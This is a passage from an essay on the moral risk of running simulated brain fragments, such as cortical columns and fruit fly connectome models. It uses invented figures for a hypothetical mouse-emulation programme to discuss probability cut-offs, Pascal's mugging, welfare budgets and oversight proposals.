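The researchers nevertheless recommended against acting on the hypothesis. Views that make subsystems likely to be conscious also make insects and mites likely to be conscious, and there are so many small animals that anyone who took the sum seriously might have to put them first. The researchers also thought the first premise was weakly supported. Studies of human brains find what accompanies people's reports of experience, not what is enough to produce experience. On the usual versions of functionalism, a state is conscious only if it has the right relations to the senses, to other states and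 to behaviour. A clump of neurons that evolved to do one job inside a larger brain is unlikely to have states with those relations.

That last objection also applies to the cortical column, whose neurons evolved to work as part of a mouse, so it gives the board a reason to keep the column's probability low. But the second premise doesn't matter for a column running alone, because the laboratory has already taken it out of the larger brain.

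Counting the columns separately does matter for the larger models. The mouse neocortex has enough neurons for about 1,300 columns. Suppose the board gives a 0.2 chance that a column conscious on its own would still be conscious inside a whole cortex, and sets every harm weight to 1. Each run of the step 3 model then contains an expected 2.6 conscious columns (1,300 × 0.01 × 0.2) in addition to the 0.3 for the model itself. The expected harm from the 200 runs at step 3 would be 580 units instead of 60. If columns had a harm weight of 0.01, they would add about 5 units.

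The researchers' most general worry was that probabilities like these are fragile. No experiment is likely to test them soon, and someone could just as easily invent a theory on which small brains have the most intense feelings. They suggested limiting how much such hypotheses influence spending. That seems right for their question, which was how to divide money between people and animals. It applies less to the laboratory, because the board has to choose a probability for the column to make any estimate at all, so it can't set that probability aside as an extra hypothesis.

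### The fruit fly simulations of 2026

The mouse programme is imaginary, but people have already run large numbers of partial brain models outside any laboratory. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, maps the connections in the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and reconstructing it took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. Google, which worked on the map, counts 125 million connections. Earlier whole-brain maps of the fly stopped at the neck, but this one includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Anyone can download it.

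Within days people had connected it to video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes simulations that played Doom and Super Mario 64 and one that moved a fly around in Minecraft. In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and when the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as a training signal. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) reports hundreds of demos by 26 September, including a simulated fly that lives on a computer desktop.

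The claims had started in March, when Andregg (2026), chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced what he called "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*. He wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that the company takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and was working to give it a rich environment. In the company's video, a simulated fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

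Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account published two days later, is much more modest. The brain is Philip Shiu and colleagues' 2024 fly model, which has roughly 50 million connections. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the model's sensory neurons, reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands to the body, and turns it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "groom". Separately trained controllers then move the legs. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, and the visual activity in the video has little effect on what the fly does.

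Critics argued that the simulated body produced most of the behavior. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports a more direct test. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to the same kind of simulated fly body, and after training the body walked too. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine it was fair to say that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly.

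Welfare estimates should therefore give almost no weight to how lifelike these flies look. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body walk, the walking is hardly evidence about what is happening in the brain model. The brain model may still feel something, but the probability that it does has to be estimated from what its neurons do, and adding a convincing body shouldn't raise that probability much.

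The demos made some people uneasy. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly. Webb, by contrast, thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient, though he doesn't believe that sentience is all or nothing, and he places ants only just above rocks. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, but the lack of respect bothers him, because people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may treat a simulated cat or a human baby the same way. Adding up the expected welfare cost over many runs can't capture this concern, which would remain even if that cost were zero for every fly simulation.

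In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. His technical points are mostly about how little of a fly the demos contain. Most of the demos whose code he could find lack a working loop from sensation to movement. The model that plays Beat Saber, a rhythm game, makes little use of what it sees, and its developer said it was overtrained on a single track. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, the map of the fly's neural connections, so the connectome hardly matters. The connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out how strong each one is, how long signals take to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells. Shiu's model fills these gaps by giving every neuron the same settings.

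These are good reasons to assign a very low probability, but not quite zero. The missing loop matters a great deal on views that tie experience to regulating a body, but much less on Lamme's view, which requires only the right local feedback. Nobody knows which details experience depends on, so the missing ones may matter too. Mineault's conclusion is probably true, but he is more certain of it than his technical points justify.

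The demos share most of their wiring, so they also share most of this uncertainty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 demos each ran for 50 hours of simulated time, and that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model of this kind feels anything. The expected total is 15 hours of fly experience, but there is a 99.9% chance that the true total is zero. If Mineault is wrong, he is likely to be wrong about a large share of the demos at once. Hundreds of people have run the model without noticing anything like suffering, but this is almost no evidence that he is right, because none of them had a way to notice it.

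## When a small probability may be ignored

With the invented figures for the fruit fly demos, there was a 99.9% chance that no simulated fly felt anything, but the expected total was 15 hours of fly experience. That total grows with every run, so a board that multiplies probabilities by amounts of harm can't ignore the risk, as many people would, unless it adopts a rule about which probabilities are too small to count.

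### How improbable harms can take over

Suppose a critic tells the mouse programme's board that every simulated neuron might be a subject that suffers as badly as a mouse. The board finds this absurd and gives it a probability of one in a million. Over all its runs, the programme simulates 4.6 billion neuron-hours (one neuron for one hour). The critic's suggestion adds 4,600 expected hours of mouse distress, about three times the 1,565 the board calculated for everything else with every harm weight set to 1. If the board lowers the probability to one in a billion, the critic can reply that a neuron's pain might be a million times worse than a mouse's.

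Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a version, adapted from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a stranger asks for a little money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But if the value of happy days has no limit, some promise is always large enough to make paying the better choice in expectation.

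Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the claim that any chance of a prize, however tiny, is better than the certainty of any finite value, provided that the prize is large enough. The equivalent claim for suffering is that any certain harm, however bad, is better than a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one.

### The case for a cut-off

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to treat probabilities below some cut-off as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea, named it Nicolausian discounting. Wilkinson describes Monton's main argument, which goes roughly like this:

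1. A common reason for maximising expected value is that it works out well in the long run. Someone who keeps choosing a 1 in 10 chance of £20 over a certain £1 will end up with about £2 per choice.
2. This needs enough repetitions. Nobody lives long enough to average out a series of one-in-a-billion chances.
3. People live only once, and care about how their lives actually go. So they have good reason to ignore outcomes that they will almost certainly never see.

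Wilkinson thinks this has some force when people are choosing for themselves. But in moral decisions, he replies, what matters is how the whole world goes, which depends on the choices of a great many people. If they all maximised expected value, even very unlikely gambles would eventually succeed.

But Wilkinson's reply works only if the long shots are independent. Uncertainty about cortical columns is mostly shared, so if columns can't be conscious, running more of them in more laboratories will never produce the expected harm. Kosonen describes a similar case. Satan repeatedly offers humanity a coin toss, where heads brings bliss on an enormous number of planets and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone. The coin is so biased that even 20 million tosses have only a one in a googolplex chance of ever producing heads. The prize is big enough that accepting maximises expected value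 every time, but refusing is almost certain to turn out better, even in the long run. Monton's argument is therefore stronger for emulations than Wilkinson's reply suggests.

Another argument, from the philosopher Nicholas Smith, is that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a rule that lets them ignore outcomes with a probability of zero must also let them ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the new rule would need a margin of error too, as would each rule after it, until people could ignore everything. This seems a good reply.

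### Why every option has a cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is hard to reject fanaticism without accepting something just as strange. In their main example, the devil offers a dying person a series of trades. They note that the same puzzle arises for suffering, and for the mouse laboratory it would go like this:

1. The laboratory is about to cause one hour of mouse distress for certain.
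2. Swapping this for a 99.9% chance of ten hours would be worse. Swapping that for a 99.8% chance of a hundred hours would be worse again.
3. Each further swap multiplies the suffering by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a percent, so each seems worse than the last.
4. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of any suffering is below 1 in 10²¹.
5. If each swap makes things worse, the final gamble is worse than the certain hour. The laboratory should then cause an hour of definite distress to avoid a harm that will almost certainly never happen.

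There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept the conclusion, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The second is to say that at some point a tiny drop in probability makes up for any increase in suffering, however large, which they call timidity. The third is to deny that if each gamble is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the first.

Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off is a form of timidity. With a cut-off of 1 in 1,000, a 0.00099 chance of a billion hours of distress counts for less than a 0.00101 chance of one hour. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible for bad outcomes, because near the cut-off it favors gambling with enormous harms.

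Cut-offs also depend on how people describe the outcomes. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems ignorable. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a column suffers, and that its suffering could then have any of 100 equally likely intensities. Each intensity has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a board that ignored every outcome with a probability below 1 in 1,000 would ignore all the suffering. Beckstead and Thomas suggest tail discounting instead, which ignores only the extremes. The board would ignore an intensity if the probability of suffering at least that bad was below 1 in 1,000, so it would ignore the nine worst intensities and count the other 91.

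Even a repaired cut-off discards information about the risks below it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who exclude improbable possibilities stop caring whether a small risk becomes much smaller, or how bad the ignored outcome would be. If the laboratory were choosing between a fragment with a 0.0009 chance of suffering and one with a chance a thousand times lower, and ignored both risks, it would have no reason to choose the safer one. Kosonen avoids the worst of this by letting the ignored possibilities break ties, as do Beckstead and Thomas.

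There is also an argument that cut-offs make choices depend on irrelevant events. The following version, with invented numbers, adapts one from Kosonen's essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*:

1. On a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect, there will be between 0 and 1,999 hours of suffering, with every whole number equally likely.
2. Option A causes one hour of suffering on Earth. The total for both planets is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 2,000.
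3. Option B causes 2,001 hours on Earth if the distant number is 0, and none otherwise. The total is then equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,999, or 2,001.
4. The two options give the same chances of the same totals, except that B has 2,001 where A has 2,000. So B is worse.
5. Suffering that nobody can affect shouldn't change which option is worse. So a 1 in 2,000 chance of 2,001 hours is worse than one certain hour, whatever happens on the distant planet.

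A wider range of numbers would make the chance as small as anyone likes, so the argument works against every cut-off. However, Kosonen shows that the principles behind steps 4 and 5 contradict each other in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, so at least one of them needs restricting. This makes the argument less secure. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends a similar argument about uncertain events in ancient Egypt and thinks it survives recent objections.

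Having no cut-off also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with a few modest assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward, and that they face the same problem with infinite harms. A reckless board would have to let the slightest possibility of endless suffering outweigh everything in its table. Christian Tarsney takes a middle position, which an online *Summary* of his paper calls permissivism. It involves preferences that are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism, because they leave some options unranked.

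None of these arguments is decisive, but they affect how a board should use a cut-off. A cut-off can stop a critic from controlling the programme by inventing ever larger harms. But it is a poor guide when a probability is close to the cut-off or when an ignored harm would be enormous, so the board should still record the risks it ignores and use them to choose between options that are otherwise equal.

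### One in a thousand

The best-known threshold for this kind of decision is 1 in 1,000. The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long propose giving at least some moral consideration to any being with at least that chance of being conscious. They start from ordinary risks such as drunk driving, which is wrong even though a given trip will probably hurt nobody. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone would be enough to count against making the trip. Likewise, if conscious beings can be harmed, a being that might be conscious might be harmed, and people should take that into account when the chance isn't negligible.

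Sebo and Long chose a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 to be generous to sceptics. Philosophers who accept a cut-off usually put it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 quadrillion, and Sebo and Long think the right figure is well below 1 in 1,000. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), Sebo writes that the cut-off should be no higher than 1 in 1,000, and leaves open whether a one in a million chance is enough. The figure is therefore meant to settle who must be included, and Sebo and Long don't conclude that a board may ignore every probability below it.

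They also distinguish the chance that a being matters from the chance that an action harms it. If there is a 1 in 40 chance that a being matters, and a 1 in 40 chance that an action would harm it if it does, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,600, which a board using this cut-off might ignore. Similarly, the mouse programme's column has a 0.01 chance of experience, which is above the cut-off. But if a conscious column has only a 1% chance of suffering during a run, the chance that a run involves suffering is 0.0001, which is below it. The board would have to consider the column, but might then decide that the risk from a run is small enough to ignore.

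One objection to a low bar is that, if there are vast numbers of insects and digital minds, people might sacrifice the interests of beings that definitely feel for the sake of things that feel nothing. Sebo and Long accept that this is a real drawback, but reply that a board can give less weight to beings that are less likely to be conscious, and that mistaking a subject for an object is usually worse than the reverse. Their reply is reasonable for a single model but less so for a million runs, because probability weighting lets large numbers of beings that are unlikely to be conscious dominate the total.

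According to Sebo, Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* gives no number but seems to assume a higher threshold, and it excludes cases where the arguments for sentience are too speculative. Boards can't reliably tell 0.0009 from 0.0011, which is a reason to avoid a number, but intuition is a poor substitute. Wilkinson cites studies in which many people treated a 1% chance of permanent harm from an operation as no worse than no risk, and jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of error as with a 1 in a million chance.

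### One run or a million

The mouse programme's least likely outcome, that local recurrence is enough for experience, has a probability of 0.01, so a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would not exclude any of the board's main estimates. Suppose the board becomes more sceptical of local recurrence and lowers its weight from 0.02 to 0.001. The column's probability of experience then falls to 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Suppose also that the laboratory plans to run columns a million times.

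Each run has a 0.0005 probability of being felt, which is below the cut-off, but the expected number of felt runs is 500. Whether the board may ignore the runs depends on why each has that probability. The table compares three possibilities.

| Source of the uncertainty | Chance that any run is felt | Felt runs if any are | Expected felt runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own independent 0.0005 chance | Almost 1 | About 500 | 500 |
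| A 0.002 chance that columns can be conscious, and if so a quarter of runs are | 0.002 | About 250,000 | 500 |
| A 0.0005 chance that columns can be conscious, and if so all runs are | 0.0005 | 1,000,000 | 500 |

If the runs are independent, the number of felt runs will almost certainly be between 400 and 600. A board that applied the cut-off to each run would therefore ignore a harm that is practically guaranteed. In the middle row, the programme's chance of harm is 1 in 500, which is above the cut-off although each run is below it. In the last row, the programme is no more likely than a single run to cause harm, so a board that uses the cut-off may ignore the programme's risk.

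Kosonen illustrates the same problem with asteroids. Many are heading for Earth, each with a tiny chance of hitting it, but at least one is very likely to hit unless they are stopped. Each of many defence teams can stop one asteroid at a small cost, but if every team ignores tiny probabilities, none of them acts. Under Kosonen's solution, Collective Difference-Making, people consider whether everyone's choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen adds that it matters whether the small probabilities are independent. Sebo also applies his test to collective actions, such as many people polluting a lake and endangering the animals in it.

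The cut-off should therefore apply to the whole programme, and the board should state how much of the uncertainty its runs share. All three rows of the table have a probability of 0.0005 per run, so the board can't tell from that figure alone whether harm is almost certain or very unlikely.

This leaves the question of what counts as one programme. With independent runs, the chance that at least one is felt passes 1 in 1,000 at the third run, so a laboratory could stay under the cut-off by registering every two runs as a separate project. Hundreds of small laboratories could also stay under it by accident if each ran a few columns. Wilkinson notes a similar difficulty for several theories of risk, which can rank options differently depending on whether a set of decisions is taken together or separately, and it isn't clear which ranking is right.

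If the runs are independent, the board should count every run of the fragment type that it can foresee, including those that other laboratories make with its published model. If the uncertainty is fully shared, the number of runs counted doesn't affect the probability that any are felt. A cut-off therefore treats a million runs and a billion runs alike, although the expected number of felt runs rises from 500 to 500,000. This is Barrington's complaint about ignored outcomes, and it is a good reason not to assume that runs below the cut-off do no expected harm.

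The board can also go wrong by applying the cut-off to each reason for concern separately. For each of twenty theories, there might be a 0.0005 chance that the theory is true and the column is conscious. If no two of the theories can be true together, these chances add up to 0.01, which is well above the cut-off. So the board should combine the probabilities of all the ways a fragment might be conscious before applying the cut-off.

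### Small probabilities that nobody has good reasons for

Suppose engineers find that a software fault causes seizure-like activity in 5 of every 10,000 runs. The chance of such activity in the next run is then about 0.0005, and further testing would make that figure more exact. The column's 0.0005 chance of being conscious, by contrast, is the product of two guesses that nobody has tested.

A board should be much slower to rely on the second kind of number. Suppose it thinks 0.0005 is probably about right but sees a 10% chance that better-informed people would say 0.05. Its overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.0055, which is about eleven times higher and above the cut-off. The fault rate is much less likely to change like this because it is based on 10,000 runs.

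Kosonen also discusses setting aside only the possibilities that people know to be false, instead of using a numerical cut-off. An engineer might know that a certain fault can't occur in a particular version of the software, but nobody knows that a column feels nothing, even if most people are confident of it. This rule therefore wouldn't set aside the possibility that a column feels something.

But a lack of evidence can't be enough to make a small probability count, or the critic's objection about suffering neurons would succeed. The critic has given no reason to think a single neuron is more likely to suffer than to enjoy itself, so the two possibilities can cancel out. The column is different because it may satisfy the local recurrence view, which neuroscientists such as Lamme defend. Even if the board gives this view very little weight, it has a reason for concern about the column that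 it doesn't have about the neuron.

Birch's approach suggests how to handle probabilities that are small only because nobody has studied the question. He calls a being an investigation priority when the evidence doesn't yet justify precautions but research is urgent. A column with a poorly supported 0.0005 probability of feeling anything belongs in this group. If a million runs are planned, the research should come first, because a finding that raised the probability to 0.05 would increase the expected number of runs in which something is felt from 500 to 50,000.

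## Choosing the order of steps and setting limits

The board now has invented figures for the probability of experience, the harm weight and the number of runs at every step of the mouse programme. It can use them to judge whether building part by part does less harm than starting with a whole brain, decide which runs to cut, and set a point at which the laboratory must stop.

### Parts first, or the whole brain at once

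The programme's expected harm was 95 hours of mouse distress with the harm weights, and 1,565 hours with every weight set to 1. One run of the whole mouse brain causes 0.5 hours, so the two totals equal 190 and 3,130 whole-brain runs. Skipping the fragments would do less expected harm if a laboratory could still get a working mouse emulation in fewer runs than that.

Nobody knows how many runs the direct plan would need, but the amount of computing gives a rough guide. The component-first plan uses 4.6 billion neuron-hours, enough for about 66 whole-brain runs, which would have an expected welfare cost of 33 hours. But 66 runs are probably too few to tune 70 million neurons at once. If the direct plan took 1,000 runs, its expected welfare cost would be 500 hours. That is five times the welfare cost of the component-first plan with the harm weights, but only a third of it without them.

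The first whole-brain runs would also contain the most errors. If a badly wired mouse suffered twice as much as a healthy one, and most runs were badly wired, the break-even points would fall to about 95 and 1,565 runs. But a badly wired model might instead stop firing and feel nothing.

Two plans with the same expected hours of distress can carry very different risks. A direct plan with 3,130 runs has an even chance of causing 3,130 hours of distress or none. With every weight set to 1, the component-first plan has the same average, but a 70% chance of causing ten hours or less and a 1% chance of causing 105,210. A board that mainly fears the worst outcome should prefer the direct plan. Building in parts also gives the laboratory chances to stop. If its step 2 models never matched the recordings, it could give up before making anything like a mouse.

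A strategy called Access Monitor Prevent provides a different argument for whole brains. Under this strategy, people may build an advanced digital system only if they can tell what it would feel. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Builders may create the system only if a series of small replacements could, in principle, turn a normally functioning person's brain into it without changing how the brain works.
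2. Suppose that the system at the end had very different experiences from the person. Somewhere in the series, two similar versions of the brain would then differ sharply, for example in whether an apple looked red or green.
3. Switching between those two versions would make the apple's colour flip back and forth while the person noticed nothing. That is hard to believe.
4. So if the system is conscious, its experiences are like the person's. The builders can monitor it for the patterns of activity that go with suffering in people, and keep it out of them.

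A finished emulation of a human brain could pass this test, but a half-built cortex could not, because no normally functioning brain works like one. We therefore can't use the argument to infer what a half-built cortex might feel. The strategy's proponents leave extending it to other animals for later work, and they don't say exactly which systems count as advanced, so the rule might not cover a column at all. Their argument shows that the step 3 model is the hardest to understand, not that it is the most likely to suffer. That is still a good reason to run it as few times as possible.

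The laboratory could also change the order of the parts. It could tune the cerebellum, which isn't central to any of the four views of consciousness, on its own with very little expected harm, and leave the cortical areas that make pain unpleasant until the end.

A small model that spans many regions is a less obvious risk. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild simulation had only 21 neurons in each region but connected many regions into a fairly complex network. Such a model takes little computing power and lets researchers check that regions work together. But people who think experience depends on how regions are connected might consider it a better candidate for consciousness than a much larger patch of cortex.

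### Where a cut saves most

Suppose the board wants to reduce the component-first programme's expected harm and is considering two cuts that give up about the same amount of computing.

| Cut | Computing given up (million neuron-hours) | Hours of distress saved, with harm weights | Hours saved, every weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 from 100,000 runs to 10,000 | 585 | 9 | 900 |
| Step 2 from 5,000 runs to 2,500 | 625 | 25 | 250 |

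Halving step 2 is the better cut with the harm weights, but without them, cutting the column runs saves more than three times as much. A board that isn't sure which weights to use should average the savings. Because 900 is so much larger than the other figures, cutting the column runs saves more on average if the board gives the second set of weights more than about a 2.4% chance of being right.

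That result depends on the column's 0.01 probability of experience, which is one of the least reliable numbers in the programme. If the board lowered it to 0.001, cutting the column runs would save at most 90 hours, and halving step 2 would be better with either set of weights.

The board should also ask whether the column runs are worth doing, since their purpose is to save trial and error later. In welfare terms, 100,000 column runs are as bad as 1,000 runs of the step 2 model with the harm weights, or 10,000 without them. They are therefore justified on welfare grounds only if they save the laboratory at least that many runs at step 2.

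### Charging every run in full

The laboratory might get from step 2 to step 3 in 50 equal additions, raising the probability of experience from 0.10 to 0.30 in increments of 0.004. If a board met before each addition and asked only how much riskier the new model was than the last one, it would see a tiny increase each time and approve all 50, without ever considering that each run of the final model would have a 0.30 chance of involving experience.

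A tenant could make the same mistake by judging each rent increase on its own. If the rent starts at £100 a month and goes up by £4 fifty times, each increase looks affordable, but the tenant ends up owing £300 a month.

If the laboratory runs the model four times after each addition, and every harm weight is 1, the 200 runs have an expected welfare cost of about 40 hours. A board that counted only the rise from the latest addition for each run would get 0.8 hours, about a fiftieth of that. The board can use the rise to decide whether to run the larger model instead of the smaller one, but it needs the full cost to decide whether to run either.

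The board can avoid the error by setting a limit at the start on the expected hours of mouse distress for the whole programme, and counting each run's expected hours in full until the limit is reached. No formula gives the right limit, but Sandberg's principle of analogy suggests a comparison with living animals. If the board would let a laboratory cause 20 mice three hours of distress each for results of similar value, it could set the limit at 60 hours.

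With the harm weights, the mouse programme would total 95 hours, which exceeds the 60-hour budget. Making both cuts in the table would reduce the total to 61 hours, and dropping seven of the 200 runs at step 3 would bring it just under 60. With every weight set to 1, the reduced programme would still total about 413 hours, nearly seven times the budget. The board therefore has to choose its weights before it sets the budget, or the laboratory will be tempted to choose whichever weights make the programme fit.

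The board might also set a second limit, on the worst outcome it takes seriously. The same cuts would lower that outcome from 105,210 hours to about 12,700. If research later changed the column's probability, the board would have to recalculate the welfare cost of all the column runs, including those already done.

### Precautions within the programme

Researchers who use living animals already follow the 3Rs, which are to replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less distress. Limiting the number and length of runs is a form of reduction. A test of how a model responds to a touch on a whisker needs seconds of simulated time, and replacing a one-hour run with a ten-minute one cuts the expected harm by five sixths. The laboratory can also publish recordings of each run so that others don't have to repeat it. Limits on run length are less suitable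 for research on learning and sleep, which take a long time even in simulation.

Leaving out distress is a form of refinement. Sandberg told Live Science that people should avoid causing emulated animals pain, perhaps by giving them "virtual painkillers" or leaving pain systems out. In a fragment, this can be as simple as giving whisker cortex the signals of ordinary touch and never those of an injury. If leaving out the areas linked to the unpleasantness of pain cut the step 3 weight from 0.5 to 0.2, that step's weighted total would fall from 30 hours to 12.

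Leaving out a model's pain systems makes it less of an emulation and useless for studying pain, and the model could still be frightened or confused. Virtual painkillers need simulated chemical signals to act on, and current models often leave out most of the brain's chemical signals. Removing other parts can also do harm. *Access Monitor Prevent* warns that taking away a system's workspace might make it less likely to be conscious but more likely to have its goals frustrated, so that the total risk of suffering rises.

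An early test could be worth more than a cap. Suppose that after 10,000 column runs, the laboratory could run a perfect test of whether columns feel anything. If the test found that they do, which has a 1% chance, the laboratory could stop and prevent 90,000 conscious runs. With every weight set to 1, the expected saving is 900 hours, the same as from the cap. But the other 99% of the time, the laboratory could go ahead with all its runs, whereas a cap would stop it whether or not columns feel anything.

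No such test exists. Sandberg thinks the first philosophically relevant evidence may come from asking a human emulation whether it is conscious and in pain. That would be too late to protect the mouse, since researchers will probably emulate animals first. Wolfson (2026), in *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research*, points out that experiments to find out whether a system is conscious may harm it, and proposes protections that increase in stages. For the mouse laboratory, the safest tests are experiments on people, because they cause no suffering in any model. People can report whether local feedback alone was enough for them to see something.

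### Review points and public records

Researchers who work with neural organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, face a similar problem. They join several organoids into "assembloids", much as the mouse programme joins circuits. Some organoids contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Current assembloids usually connect two to four types of organoid, but researchers could add more.

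In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and others met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to oversee this work. The conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* records their view that existing committees review one protocol at a time and can't track what builds up across many laboratories. One working group noted that nobody knows how much of this research is under way because there is no central repository.

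Participants proposed agreeing in advance which combinations of size, complexity and function would require ethical review. They also suggested comparing organoids with animals of known capacities, and watching for signs such as sustained rhythms or responses to stimuli. The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research currently require researchers only to report work on organoids in a dish, however complex the tissue is.

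Review points like these can be useful even if they don't fall where consciousness begins, just as a fixed voting age is useful even though it doesn't mark the day people become able to judge politicians. The board could review the mouse programme before the laboratory adds the first loops between cortex and thalamus, again before the first long-range connections, and again before the brainstem. Because much can change within a step, the board could add a review whenever the laboratory has used a quarter of its budget, or whenever a touch sets off activity in more than a tenth of the cortex. At each review, the board should consider the full welfare cost of the remaining runs.

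Ordering the steps and setting limits both require records. A useful entry would give the model, the length of the run, whether it started from silence or from the activity of an awake mouse, and the probability and weight the board used. Public records would let other laboratories add their runs of the same model to the total, which no board can do alone.

### Who decides, and who enforces

The mouse programme's board chose its own probabilities and limits, but the public might reasonably want a say. Sebo describes Birch's framework for such cases, which calls a being a sentience candidate if the evidence suggests a realistic possibility that it is sentient. Policymakers should then take precautions in proportion to the risk, without waiting for certainty. To decide what is proportionate, they would convene citizens' assemblies, whose randomly selected members discuss a policy and make non-binding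 recommendations to the government. Birch wants people to think ahead about emulated brains, which might become candidates.

An assembly would ask whether each precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent. A cap of 10,000 column runs, for example, is permissible because it breaks no obvious law or ethical rule. To judge whether it is adequate, the assembly would have to decide if the remaining risk, 100 expected hours with every weight set to 1, is acceptable. It might find the cap unnecessary if columns cannot feel bad. Consistency would be awkward to show, because neuroscientists have run column models for years without a cap, and the assembly would have to explain what had changed.

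This procedure works even when people disagree about theories of consciousness, and it gives decisions a public legitimacy that a laboratory's own board lacks. But it still needs rough estimates of how likely the harm is and how large it might be, because without them nobody can tell whether a cap is adequate. Assemblies are also too slow to approve each of fifty additions to a cortex, so they are better suited to setting the overall limit.

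Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, worries more about enforcement. An emulation is extremely vulnerable because whoever controls the computer controls everything that happens to the emulation. Chomanski rejects both leaving its creators unregulated and banning emulation, since a ban would give up the benefits and might encourage a black market. Metzinger has called for a ban, initially until 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. Such a ban would not prevent harm that builds up slowly in models nobody considers conscious, unless it also covered fragments.

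Chomanski suggests licences for creators, monitoring, and punishment for abuse, but doubts that official bodies would reliably provide them. Regulators can also be selfish or ignorant, and there is little solid evidence about how well research review boards protect anyone. The US Animal Welfare Act would be a poor model for protecting an emulated mouse, since it excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most.

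Chomanski proposes protecting human emulations through competition. They could earn money, pay firms to protect them and switch firms if one did badly. An emulated mouse can't do this, so Chomanski suggests letting other people sue on its behalf and keep part of the damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse. They would also profit if abuse happened, but companies that sold liability insurance to emulation builders might help to prevent it.

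Liability insurance might work for a whole emulated mouse that someone had clearly mistreated. It would work much less well for fragments, because a court would have to find that something had suffered, and there may be no fact about whether a borderline model did. Insurers would also charge for the chance of losing a lawsuit rather than the chance of causing pain, so a laboratory running a million columns might pay almost nothing. A budget suits such cases better because it counts the risk against the laboratory whether or not anyone can prove harm.

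Few of these measures are in force for brain emulations. The 3Rs guide research on living animals, and the stem cell society's guidelines cover organoids. According to Sebo, Birch's work has persuaded some policymakers to start considering the welfare of invertebrates, but that is still far from considering the welfare of emulations. The Asilomar Conference recommended, among other things, a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* calls on organisations involved in AI research to set their own policies.

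The closest thing to a code for the field is the *Ethics Framework* of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit organisation that promotes brain emulation. The framework includes principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, along with the question of whether an emulation has interests that deserve moral consideration. The foundation describes it as a living document, open to public comment. As of December 2025, *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) listed it as in development.

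### The objection that the harm is speculative

Many neuroscientists would object that these limits would hold back useful research to prevent a harm that may never happen. The field's record supports this objection. In Caviola and Saad's survey, participants argued that whole brain emulations won't arrive soon, and one cited the Human Brain Project, a European effort that ran from 2013 to 2023 and missed many of its goals. According to the Carboncopies Foundation, nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

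The drawbacks of limits, by contrast, are real. Models of cortex may help researchers understand disease, and families affected by brain disorders told the Asilomar meeting that they don't want organoid research to slow down. Participants there wanted simple, light oversight and warned that a bureaucratic system would fail. Cutting the mouse programme's column runs by 90% would give up 585 million neuron-hours of research because of a 1% guess. A strict budget might even increase suffering if it stopped the emulation, which might not feel distress, and the laboratory went back to experiments on living mice, which certainly would.

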